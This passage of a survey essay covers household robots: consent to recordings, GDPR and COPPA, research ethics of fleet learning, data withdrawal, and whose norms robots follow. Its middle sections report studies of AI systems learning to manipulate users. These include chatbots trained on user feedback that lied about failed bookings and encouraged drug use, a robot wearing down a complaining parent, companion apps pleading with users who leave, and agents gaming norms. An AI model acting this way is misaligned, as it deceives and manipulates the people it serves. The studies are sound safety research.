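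The cleaner understands the robot, but she isn't free toَrefuse it if objecting to the cameras may lose her the work. The recordings could show how long she rests, and they might help to train a machine that does her job. For *Balancing Power Dynamics in Smart Homes*, Bernd, Abu-Salma and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 childcare workers in the United States about smart home cameras. Whether the workers wanted to set conditions on the footage, and whether they could, depended on how much power the employer had over them and on ideas about who should control information in a home. It also depended heavily on what the employer did with the recordings.

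Some cleaners may welcome a robot. One in China, who works beside a data-gathering robot from the company X Square, told AFP (*AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms*, 2026) that it had reduced her workload "a bit". But she was speaking to a reporter while on the job, and she was talking about the work, not the cameras. The family can avoid the question of consent by docking the robot and switching off its cameras while the cleaner is there. They lose a few hours of robot time a week, but the cleaner is doing the housework during those hours.

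A guest can refuse by leaving, but few people walk out of a dinner because of a camera. The parents should tell guests in the invitation, when saying no is still easy, or put the robot away for the evening. Two older studies suggest that guests would like a say. *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014) reports interviews with 31 people in cafés who were near a person wearing camera glasses. Most were indifferent or negative, and people were interested in being asked before anyone recorded them. *Privacy Perceptions and Designs of Bystanders in Smart Homes* (Yao, Basdeo and colleagues, 2019) reports discussions and design sessions with 18 people, where one idea was for visitors to ask for some control over the devices.

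These studies are too small to show how common any view is, and none of them involved a robot. A robot's camera moves around the home and a person may be watching through it, so people could well object to it more than to a camera on a shelf. But they may instead get used to it within a week, as many have with doorbell cameras.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to recordings of identifiable people. It exempts what a private person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", so a father who films his daughter and the robot for her grandparents needs no legal basis for the recording.

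The household exemption covers the family but not a company that collects the footage for its own purposes, so a maker that trains on the recordings owes duties to everyone in them, including the cleaner and the guests. iRobot accepted in its test agreement that it was the "controller" of the data, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use it. The owner can also lose the exemption. In the 2014 Ryneš case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Czech homeowner's use of a security camera that filmed the public street was not a purely household activity. A robot that films the street while taking out the trash could raise the same issue.

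The GDPR does not always require consent. A company may claim a legitimate interest in using the data, unless the interests of the people recorded outweigh it, and children's interests need particular care. People can object to the use of their data on this basis. If the company relies on consent, that consent must meet most of the conditions above and be as easy to withdraw as to give. For online services offered directly to children, each country sets the age at which a child can consent alone, between 13 and 16. The fifteen-year-old's own agreement to such a service would count in some countries but not in others.

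The United States has no general federal privacy law, but its children's privacy rule, COPPA, requires online services to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information, including video, from children under 13. The notice has to be separate from the privacy policy, as FF, which runs a robot programming platform for young people, acknowledges in its documents. Amendments that companies had to follow by April 2026 also require separate parental consent for most disclosures to third parties and bar companies from keeping a child's data indefinitely.

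COPPA would protect the three-year-old well if it applied, but it covers a company only if its service is aimed at children or it actually knows it is collecting a child's data. A maker could argue that its tidying robot is for adults, though that argument is weaker once an operator has watched a toddler through the cameras for an hour. The fifteen-year-old, the grandmother and the cleaner are all too old for COPPA to protect.

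In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over American regulators' charges that it had kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa home assistant indefinitely and failed to honor parents' requests to delete them.

### Is learning in homes research on people?

Medical and academic researchers may not usually experiment on people without their consent and the approval of an independent committee. Some of what robot makers do in homes looks similar, and one can argue from this that they need the same permission:

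1. The maker gathers information about identifiable people, by recording them or by having a robot interact with them.
2. It does so systematically, to find out what works in homes in general.
3. These people bear some risk, and much of the benefit goes to the maker and to later customers.
4. An activity with these features is research on human subjects, even if a company does it to improve a product.
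5. Research on human subjects requires consent from each subject and independent review.

The first three premises describe learning across a fleet fairly well. A maker with robots in 10,000 homes like this one would gather information about 40,000 bystanders, not counting guests. The fifth premise is standard in research ethics, although committees can waive consent for some low-risk studies.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. The usual reply is that all products improve through use. A restaurant drops a dish that customers leave on their plates, and a dishwasher company studies the pumps that come back broken. Neither seeks approval from an ethics committee, and it would be absurd to require it. Defenders of the argument can answer that a restaurant doesn't film its customers' children at home. That difference is a good reason for strict privacy rules, but it doesn't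 turn product improvement into research.

American law doesn't settle the question of consent. The federal rule on human subjects defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", which could include a good deal of robot training, but the rule binds mainly research that the government funds or regulates. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that Facebook had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to study their moods. The journal noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the rule. Many people were still angry that Facebook had experimented on its users.

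A family seems to be using a product, rather than taking part in an experiment, if the robot would have done the same thing even if nobody were going to learn from it. If a mug slips during an ordinary lift, recording it raises questions of privacy but not of experimentation. If the robot tries an unfamiliar grip because the maker needs data on that grip, the people nearby are subjects in an experiment. People are also subjects when a maker installs a less tested policy in half of its customers' homes to compare it with the old one.

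On this view, the argument holds for deliberate exploration and trials of unproven policies, but not for ordinary recordings. Makers could accept that, because RECAP's robot mostly repeats the actions that already seem best, and a committee would have little to review unless the maker added riskier exploration. Where review did apply, it would also limit what parents could consent to on a child's behalf. American rules on research with children allow only slightly more than minimal risk when a study offers the child no direct benefit. Practising with hot tea beside a toddler would exceed that limit even if her parents had consented.

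### Withdrawing after the model has learned

If the parents change their minds after a year, they can stop new recordings at once by switching the robot off, and the maker can delete its stored footage. But the maker has already trained versions of the policy on that footage, and may have installed them in thousands of other homes.

Tau tells customers about this limit. According to KTVU, it will delete footage on request and not use it again, but it can't remove a visit that is already in the training pipeline or "un-train" a finished model. The GDPR is not much stricter about past use, since withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use unlawful. American regulators have sometimes gone further. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face recognition models built with its users' photos. For a robot maker, a similar order could mean withdrawing its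 robots' control policy from every home.

How much this matters depends partly on what the model could reveal. A policy that outputs only arm movements is unlikely to reveal what a family's kitchen looks like. A model that generates video, as 1X's does, might in principle reproduce something close to a scene it was trained on. Even without that risk, people may object if a company keeps profiting from footage they have withdrawn, although one family contributes very little to a large model.

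Makers could offer more than Tau does. A maker that restarted each round of training from the original model, as in RECAP, could leave out the recordings of any family that withdrew. The next version would then contain nothing learned from those recordings, provided they had never been used in pre-training. If 1% of 10,000 families withdrew in a year, a maker that retrained monthly would drop about eight families' data each time, which should cost it very little. The maker could promise this in the contract, with a date by which the new version would replace the old one.

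Withdrawal is harder for people who aren't customers. A guest who wants her face deleted has no account, and because Tau doesn't match faces across visits, it could find her footage only if she remembered when she was there. Facial recognition would make the search easier, but it would be worse for her privacy than the footage. When the three-year-old turns eighteen, she may not want a company to hold video of her early childhood, but she may not know that the recordings exist. The maker could avoid this by deleting footage of children after a few months unless their parents renew permission.

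## Robots that learn to influence the people they live with

After a family has lived with a robot for a year, they may want different things from it, and the robot's behavior may be part of the reason. This matters most when the reward depends on what the family thinks. The maker might score the robot on the family's ratings, on how often they correct it, or on whether they keep paying for it. The robot can then raise its score either by doing chores better or by changing the people who judge it, and training favors whichever raises the score more.

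Influence is any change in what a person believes, wants or does that would not have happened without the robot. It can be unintentional, as when a robot vacuum gets stuck on socks and its owners start picking them up. Persuasion is influence through reasons that a person can examine and reject, and it is normally intentional. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgment, for example by using guilt, false urgency or the person's poor memory.

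Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. If it does, a robot without aims of its own can't manipulate anyone, although its maker can. But the effect on the family is the same either way. A more useful test for a learned policy is whether training favored a behavior because it bypassed someone's judgment. An engineer can investigate that without settling what, if anything, the robot intends.

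### Fewer complaints, more mess

Suppose the robot's maker deducts 10 points from its score for each complaint and 2 points for the time and battery charge used in an evening's tidying. The mother complains about 80% of the messes she finds, and the father never complains.

mother home: tidying costs 2, leaving the mess costs 0.8 × 10 = 8

only father home: tidying costs 2, leaving the mess costs 0

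The robot learns to tidy only when the mother is home. The grandmother could trip over the toys on any evening, but if she forgets to complain, she has no effect on the robot's score.

So far the robot has adapted to the family without changing anyone's mind. Now suppose it responds to every complaint with two minutes of questions about what exactly was wrong. After ten rounds of this the mother mostly gives up, and from then on she complains about only 10% of messes. Leaving the mess now costs 1 point an evening, which is less than tidying. Her first ten complaints cost 100 points and take about 12.5 evenings, so over n evenings with her at home:

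cost of always tidying = 2n

cost of never tidying = 100 + (n − 12.5)

Never tidying scores better than tidying after about 88 evenings. A robot trained on one evening at a time would keep tidying for her, because 2 is less than 8. But if the maker tried both policies in customers' homes for six months and kept the one with the better score, it would choose the one that wears her down, even if nobody at the company knew why it scored better.

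### Whose preferences count, and when

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the general version of this problem. Ordinary RL describes the world as a state, s, and treats what people want as fixed. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge the system. Each action, a, can change both:

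(s, θ) and action a → (new s, new θ)

The score for an action, R_θ, depends on θ, the cognitive state of the person judging it. A system influences someone if their θ develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. Researchers tried this same baseline, among others, for side effects.

In one example, a recommender system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates seeing conspiracy content at −100 at first, but at +100 once he believes in it. The designers have to decide which of his ratings to count, and each obvious answer has a problem.

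They could use Bob's past preferences, fixed at the start. That protects him if he starts out sensible, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, even if he later begins to doubt. In the example household, the grandmother may want to make her own tea when the robot arrives. If she scalds herself a year later and would rather have it brought to her, a robot trained on her old wishes would still leave her to make it herself. Using past preferences doesn't rule out influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

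Scoring each moment by what Bob wants at that moment rewards the system for changing what he wants. The system loses 100 points at the first step, recovers them at the second, and has a net gain from the third onward. A robot trained this way might start making the grandmother's tea for her against her wishes if she would come to like being served.

Judging by future preferences is worse, because Bob's early objections don't count at all. Converting him is then worthwhile after a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, where people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

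Shorter training horizons help only partly. They remove the incentive for slow influence, such as wearing down the mother, but a system that optimizes only one step ahead will still choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes after the click.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The strictest accepts a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is doing nothing. They conclude that all eight objectives either allow bad influence or are too restrictive to be useful, though they point out that people help each other acceptably without a theory of acceptable influence. For a household robot, it is probably easier to keep the family's reactions out of the reward than to find the right formula for including them.

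### Chatbots trained on their users

The best evidence that training can produce manipulation comes from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. The chatbots behaved well at first, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. They learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. They also learned to encourage users who wanted to return to drugs and rewarded encouragement.

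In one test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and gave everyone else sensible answers. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change. Adding safety examples to the training did little, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking test, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of traveling instead.

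Some of the models wrote out their reasoning, which usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so it doesn't show whether the model intended anything. The study also used simulated users and small models, with at most 27 billion parameters.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes similar training on real people. Meta refined its social chatbots over 15 versions, and in seven-day trials 7 of the 8 versions released after launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth. The main reward came from a model that predicted which replies trained annotators would prefer. The team also used predictions of whether a user would keep chatting within ten minutes to help select training examples, but left open how to use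 such signals in RL itself. These results are good evidence that a company can train a product to hold people's attention, but they aren't evidence of manipulation, and a week is too short to tell whether people who chat more are better off.

### Apps that make it hard to leave

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when someone says goodbye. The researchers had a language model play the user in 1,200 short conversations across six apps. Five of the apps replied manipulatively to 37.4% of farewells on average, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

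The team then ran an experiment in which 1,161 adults chatted with a bot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| The bot's reply to "goodbye" | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hinted that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
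| Described grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demanded an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complained that the user was leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleaded that it needed the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. In a sample of people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many still stayed polite. A manufacturer that measured success by minutes of use would have counted all of this engagement as success.

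De Freitas and colleagues don't establish how the apps came to reply this way. Somebody may have written the pleas into the apps' instructions, or training may have favored them. Flourish's result suggests the pleas are avoidable in either case.

### Children who agree with robots

The experiments on robots and conformity used scripted machines that did not learn. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after three small humanoid robots had answered aloud. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the robots all gave the same wrong answer. Adults ignored the robots' answers, although other adults went along with human actors who did the same thing. Children aged seven to nine made more mistakes on those rounds than children tested alone, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'.

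Only 22 children sat with the robots, and they may have been deferring to the adult who introduced the robots. A single household robot may also exert less pressure than three that agree. On the other hand, many questions at home are harder to check than the length of a line. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) notes that findings on adults are inconsistent and that people may conform more when the answer is ambiguous. For example, a grandmother who is unsure whether she has taken her pills might well accept the robot's answer.

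The evidence conflicts on how much children as young as three trust robots compared with people. Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024), in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a person and a robot naming objects. The children preferred whichever had been accurate before, and leaned toward the robot when both had been accurate. They tended to think that an unreliable person, but not an unreliable robot, was wrong on purpose. A symposium abstract from the Society for Research in Child Development reports that three-year-olds always trusted the human too much. Neither result shows how children would treat a robot they see every day.

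### Talking toys

Chatbot toys have already brought this technology to three-year-olds. The American consumer group PIRG tested seven of them for its 2026 report, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Two gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous things. A stuffed panda listed ten places to look for knives. The toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, which a short safety test could miss. A teddy bear that had failed the year before now ended inappropriate conversations, so makers can fix at least some of these faults. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the flagged toys, according to Belsky's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (2026).

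These failures mostly involve content, and the tests don't show that any toy learned to manipulate children. However, two toys in PIRG's 2025 tests sometimes discouraged testers from leaving (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested the toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, rated the category's overall risk "Unacceptable" and listed attachment among its concerns.

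### What carries over to a robot at home

None of this research tested a robot that learned from the people it lived with, but the mechanism that Williams and colleagues demonstrated doesn't depend on language. It needs a score that people can raise, differences between those people, and enough practice to learn what works on each of them. A household robot sees the same few people every day, so it can learn who complains without reading a description of them. It can also affect them without speaking, by standing in a doorway or choosing when to vacuum.

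Physical practice is slow, so such strategies are harder to discover in one home, but a fleet of 10,000 robots would find them sooner. In RECAP, the method for training robot arms described earlier, hired raters judge whether the laundry is folded, so pleasing a particular family brings no reward. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about its paid annotators, so it can't target their individual weaknesses. Makers therefore have good reason to keep outside raters, even though customers' ratings are free. They should also check whether the robot works equally well for each member of a household, because an average would hide poor performance on evenings when only the father is home.

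A company that charges a monthly fee for its robot has a reason to make the robot hard to give up. If the robot talks, it may also use the tactics some chatbots use to keep people talking. The maker can test for this cheaply by giving the robot a few thousand differently worded commands to switch off and checking that it never pleads, stalls or hints at a secret.

### Attachment and deception

The three-year-old may come to love the robot, even if it only picks up her toys. Vollmer and colleagues cite research in which people, especially younger ones, easily formed strong bonds with social robots and could be distressed when someone mistreated one.

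The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected to robot pets for older people in 2002. He argued that their owners benefit only by deluding themselves that the machine cares about them, and that it is wrong to encourage this. In 2010, Noel and Amanda Sharkey argued that leaving children largely in the care of robots could damage their emotional development, because a robot can't respond to a child as a caring adult does.

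The Sharkeys' argument applies to a robot that replaces a parent for much of the day, and much less to one that tidies while a parent plays with the child. Sparrow's argument can't be right about every case, since a person can enjoy a robot's company without mistaking it for a person, just as they can enjoy a novel without mistaking it for real life. But the grandmother may lose track of the difference between a robot and a person, and the child may not yet have learned it. A robot that tells either of them it missed them is deceiving them, even if they find it comforting. A tidying robot can do its job without saying this, and its maker can train it not to.

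There is also evidence that companion machines can help people. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) ran a trial of Paro, a robotic seal, with 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes. Residents engaged more with Paro than with the same seal switched off, though the switched-off seal did equally well on one measure of emotion. De Freitas and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI companions reduced loneliness. Whether the grandmother benefits depends mostly on whether the robot adds to the company she has or replaces it. She gains if it folds the laundry and her daughter spends the saved time with her. But if her family visits her room less because the robot is there, she is probably worse off, even if she enjoys talking to it.

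*给“机器人进家”多点耐心* (2026), a commentary in People's Daily Overseas Edition, argues that robots can ease loneliness but cannot replace family affection. It warns that human-like voices and expressions easily make older people and children emotionally dependent, and asks makers to get consent from relatives or guardians and to provide a single control that shuts the robot down.

Attachment also leaves people exposed to the maker's business decisions. In December 2024 Embodied, the company behind the children's robot Moxie, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working without its servers. Parents had to explain this to children who thought of Moxie as a friend. The company later released software that let owners run the robot themselves, but few parents have the skill to set up a server. An update can cause a similar loss even when the company survives. According to De Freitas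 and colleagues, some users of the companion app Replika reacted with something like grief after an update removed erotic roleplay.

The three-year-old would probably get over the loss of the robot, but the grandmother might keep asking where it had gone. Makers could reduce this harm by designing the robot so that its basic functions work without their servers, and by announcing a closure months ahead so that the family can gradually use it less.

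### Rules for companion products

California's first law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. In September the governor signed 13 more laws to protect children from technology (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*), including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The state will also pause sales of AI chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January, according to a blog post (toynews-online.biz, 2026, *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?*). A blog post is weak evidence for so large a step, and such a pause might not cover a robot sold to adults for housework.

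China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft barred providers from aiming to replace users' social contact or make them dependent, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Minors would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship, and services could not imitate an older user's relatives. In July 2026 two Chinese industry bodies issued a voluntary initiative on companion humanoids, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). The initiative followed the launch of UBTech's U1 robots, which had drawn more than 13,000 advance orders. UBTech says the robot recognizes over 20 emotions with more than 90% accuracy. That could help it detect when someone is upset, but it would also give a maker an easy signal to use as a reward.

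The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting a person's behavior, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the maker intended the distortion. This suits learned policies, because a robot can learn to manipulate people without its maker intending it. A separate provision protects people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Both provisions apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A robot that taught the grandmother to skip her medicine could meet that condition, but one that taught the mother to stop complaining about toys on the floor would not.

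## Whose norms the robot should follow

A manufacturer can have outside raters score its robot so that the robot doesn't learn to manage a family's reactions. But those raters then decide what counts as good behavior in a home they have never seen. If the robot carries clean laundry into a fifteen-year-old's room without knocking, a rater who grew up in a house where nobody knocked may well mark that as a success.

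Knocking is a norm, a shared expectation about what people do, may do or must not do in a given setting. A preference can belong to one person alone. The father may like his towels folded in thirds, but the robot doesn't break a norm by folding them in half. A value is a broader aim, such as privacy or safety, that people use to justify norms. Two families can value privacy equally and still disagree about whether a robot should knock or stay out. A law is a rule that the state enforces, and few laws cover knocking on bedroom doors within a family.

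Two norms conflict when both apply and the robot can't satisfy both, as when it must deliver the laundry before dinner but stay out of occupied bedrooms. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) gives the everyday example of someone who ought to help their sister cook, though she has told them not to. Resolving a conflict means ranking some norms above others, as *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) points out. Somebody always chooses the ranking, even if only by deciding how to train the robot.

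### How norms get into a robot

In RECAP, the robot learns norms through the raters' success labels, which can't record that it put the laundry in the drawer but walked in on a boy getting dressed. If the raters never thought about knocking, the robot learns that knocking doesn't matter.

Corrections from the family are closer to home. Frye and Feige designed their question-asking agent with "family norms" in mind. When it is unsure, it offers its human parent two actions, and the parent picks one, accepts either or rejects both. Training then shifts the policy toward the parent's choices. The experiments had only one parent, so nobody disagreed. If the mother always chose knocking and the father always chose walking in, the policy that best fits their answers would be:

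probability of knocking = answers for knocking ÷ all answers

If both parents answered the same number of questions, the robot would knock on a random half of its visits, which neither parent asked for. If the father was home more and answered three out of four questions, it would knock on a quarter of its visits. The teenager would have no influence unless the robot asked him too.

Rules written in logic make the ranking explicit. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) gave a simulated vacuum robot four weighted rules: keep the rooms clean (1), don't talk to people who are speaking (5), don't get damaged (200) and don't let people get injured (40,000). The robot may suspend a rule, but it incurs a penalty equal to the rule's weight for every time step it does so. The penalty at each step counts 0.99 times as much as at the step before.

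In one test, vacuuming a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle would dry in three steps. Waiting cost 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97, far less than 200, so the robot waited. In another, broken glass lay on the floor while a person was on the phone in the next room. The robot could vacuum up the glass and damage itself, at a cost of 200. It could also interrupt the call with a warning and then leave the glass where it was:

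cost of warning = 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 103.96

The 0.8 is the chance that the person is still on the phone when the robot arrives, and the last term, 100, is the penalty for leaving the room dirty forever. The robot interrupted the call and never cleaned up the glass.

A parent with a three-year-old would object to that, and could see from the numbers why it happened. That is an advantage over a policy made of billions of numbers. But someone has to write every rule and choose every weight beforehand. The method also assumes that the robot knows the exact probability of each result of its actions, and it quickly becomes too slow as rules are added. At each step, four rules can be kept or suspended in 16 combinations, and twenty rules in more than a million.

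*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) combines written norms with reinforcement learning. Software advisors argue over whether a norm applies in the current situation, and the agent learns to do its task while complying with the norms that apply. The design builds on an earlier one whose advisors represented parties such as the user, law enforcement and the manufacturer, and a designer could add an advisor for bystanders.

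Alcaraz also studies norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to get around a norm, much as it might hack a reward. If the rule against entering the teenager's room applies only when his door is shut, the robot could learn to leave the door ajar whenever it drops off the laundry.

A robot can also weigh the reasons people give. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe one that mediates between a caregiver and the person receiving care during a test of frailty. Every option and every reason starts with a score between 0 and 1. The software adds up the scores of the reasons for an option and subtracts those against it, which gives E. If E is positive:

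strength of option = starting score + (1 − starting score) × E² ÷ (1 + E²)

If E is negative, the option loses strength in a similar way. Suppose tidying the teenager's room starts at 0.5, his mother's reason for it scores 0.8 and his reason against it scores 0.6. E is 0.2, and the option rises to 0.52. If the scores are swapped, E is -0.2 and the option falls to 0.48. With this method, a family can see exactly what they disagree about, and they can add or change reasons without retraining the robot. The method doesn't determine whose reason should start with the higher score.

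A robot can also learn norms by watching how people behave. Wu and Lin assume that most human behavior is ethical. Their method penalizes an action only if people almost never do it, and rewards one only if people nearly always do. If half of all families knock before entering a bedroom, the robot learns nothing about knocking. But a robot that watches a single family, and sees both parents walk in on their son, will learn to do the same. People also follow norms that most of them privately dislike, because each assumes that the others care about them, and a robot that copies this behavior makes such norms harder to drop.

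*COMMET* (2025) uses much less data. Its home robot gives a language model five past cases and asks it to predict what the user would want in a new one. In some cases, another person tries to give the robot orders, and the instructions still base the decision on the user's preferences.

Makers can also write a constitution, a list of principles in ordinary language for the model to follow. Sermanet and colleagues published a method for generating robot constitutions in 2025. A family can read a constitution more easily than a table of weights. But "respect privacy" doesn't specify whether the robot should knock or stay out, and writing the principle down doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it when it would otherwise do something else.

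### Telling a robot which value comes first

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested whether models can do that. Its benchmark, RobotValues, has 8,707 household scenes and 59,612 candidate actions. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. A robot that puts safety first would mop the floor, and one that puts her feelings first would try to comfort her.

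Language models wrote the scenes, starting from the profiles of real respondents to the World Values Survey in 64 countries. The models also proposed actions for the robot, wrote imagined reactions from the people affected, and used those reactions to work out which value each action served. An image generator then drew what the robot would see. Automatic checks and one researcher's review of the images removed almost half of the original 16,000 scenes.

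The team tested ten image-and-text models used in robotics. It first asked each model to pick the most appropriate action, then compared the value behind that action with the values behind the actions it rejected. The models tended to choose actions that reflected safety or accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing) and to pass over actions that protected privacy or sensitive information.

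The team then told the models which value to put first. When that value matched the one behind a model's earlier choice, the model picked a correct action 65% to 80% of the time. When the two values conflicted, it was correct 13% to 25% of the time, while guessing would have been correct about 20% of the time. Misunderstanding explains only part of the failure. Even when a model correctly identified which value an action served, it followed the conflicting instruction only 16% to 29% of the time.

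Parents who tell a robot based on one of these models to put privacy first therefore can't count on it to obey. A written constitution would have the same problem, since it also relies on a model following a stated priority. With further training, Han and colleagues raised one model's accuracy on the conflicting cases from 18% to 78%. However, the same process produced the training and test labels, so the model may partly have learned patterns specific to the models that generated them. On an outside test of text answers, its accuracy rose only from 48% to 53.5%.

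The results depend heavily on machine judgment. Two of the researchers checked about 100 items at each of four stages and mostly agreed with the automatic checks, but no real household said what it would want from the robot. Only one person is visible in 61% of the scenes, so the benchmark tests conflicts between values better than conflicts between family members. The models chose from written lists and didn't control a robot. Han and colleagues left out closed models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which may follow instructions better. The privacy finding is still a warning, because nobody seems to have chosen that ranking on purpose.

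### What people say a robot should do

Li, Milani and colleagues surveyed 301 people in the United States and 435 in China on similar questions for *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (2019). Participants saw 15 household scenarios and rated each possible action from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Situation | What the robot does | United States | China |
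| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fire or burst pipe while the owner is in the bathroom | Enters at once | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knocks first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| A dinner guest may be allergic to a dish | Interrupts to tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Does nothing, out of politeness | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| Someone asks about an outfit | Answers honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| | Answers tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 |
| Payment details are missing from a grocery order | Asks the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 |
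| | Looks them up in past orders | 3.72 | 4.47 |

In the allergy case, both groups gave their highest rating to telling only the owner. The details also mattered, as people were more willing to have the robot walk into the bathroom for a fire than for a burst pipe.

Giving robots one set of manners for America and another for China would be a mistake. Nationality explained only about 4% of the variation in ratings for entering the bathroom at once, so a family's country is a poor predictor of what that family wants. The exception was the allergy case, where nationality explained 39% of the variation in ratings for doing nothing. Li and colleagues suggest that food allergies are less common in Asia and that people there take them less seriously. If so, the two groups may have disagreed about the danger as much as about manners. The Chinese participants were also about ten years younger on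 average and more often women, and all participants rated a robot they had only imagined.

### Who should decide

Arnold and Scheutz (2017) ask in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* whether a robot works for the person in front of it, whoever bought it or the wider community. They consider ranking these interests a more realistic ethical problem than choosing an action everyone agrees on, such as fetching the right object.

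The simplest answer is that the owner decides, but buying a robot doesn't give anyone authority over other people. The case for the owner is that the parents know their home better than any company does, they paid for the robot, and a robot that takes orders from one source is easier to predict. Many people also seem to expect the owner to decide. When Li and colleagues asked whether a robot that had seen an accident should give evidence, participants rated "only if the owner says so" 5.40 on average and "always tell the truth" 4.71. Still, if the grandmother had paid for the robot, that would give her no more right to send it into her daughter's bedroom. The parents have authority over their son because they are his parents, and that authority has the same limits whoever owns the robot.

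The maker could decide instead. It can test a rule in many homes before release, protect guests and children the same way everywhere, and build the robot to refuse orders that no decent owner would give. It has to decide some things anyway, since every robot arrives with default behavior. However, a maker has commercial interests, and its staff bring their own habits to the work. *What Norms Are Social Robots Reflecting* (Tanqueray and Larsson, 2023) describes how informal social norms from outside the law guide robot development. *Towards a Socio-Legal Robotics* (Larsson, Liinason and colleagues, 2023) cites an argument that devices for the home still reproduce traditional housewife ideals. A robot that asks the mother every question about laundry would spread one such ideal to thousands of homes.

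A compromise is to let the law set minimum standards and let the owner decide the rest. Families already treat hired help this way. A cleaner follows the household's rules but shouldn't help to lock somebody in. Lawmakers also have a better claim than a company to set rules for everyone, at least where they are elected. But the law leaves much of family life alone, for good reasons, and the owner would decide everything it doesn't cover. The teenager would have some protection against the maker's use of his recordings but hardly any against his parents.

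If everyone affected had a say, the people who live with the robot's mistakes could help prevent them. They also know things the owner doesn't, such as which noises wake a grandmother. But the household would have to decide whether a cleaner who comes once a week gets a vote, and who speaks for a three-year-old. A majority can also choose rules that keep the house tidier but make life worse for one person.

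The last answer protects that person by letting each family member decide about their own body, room, belongings and recordings, because they are usually the one most affected. The grandmother, for example, decides whether to keep her letters or throw them away. But people's areas of control overlap. Music from one bedroom can keep someone in the next one awake, and a recording of a family argument includes several people.

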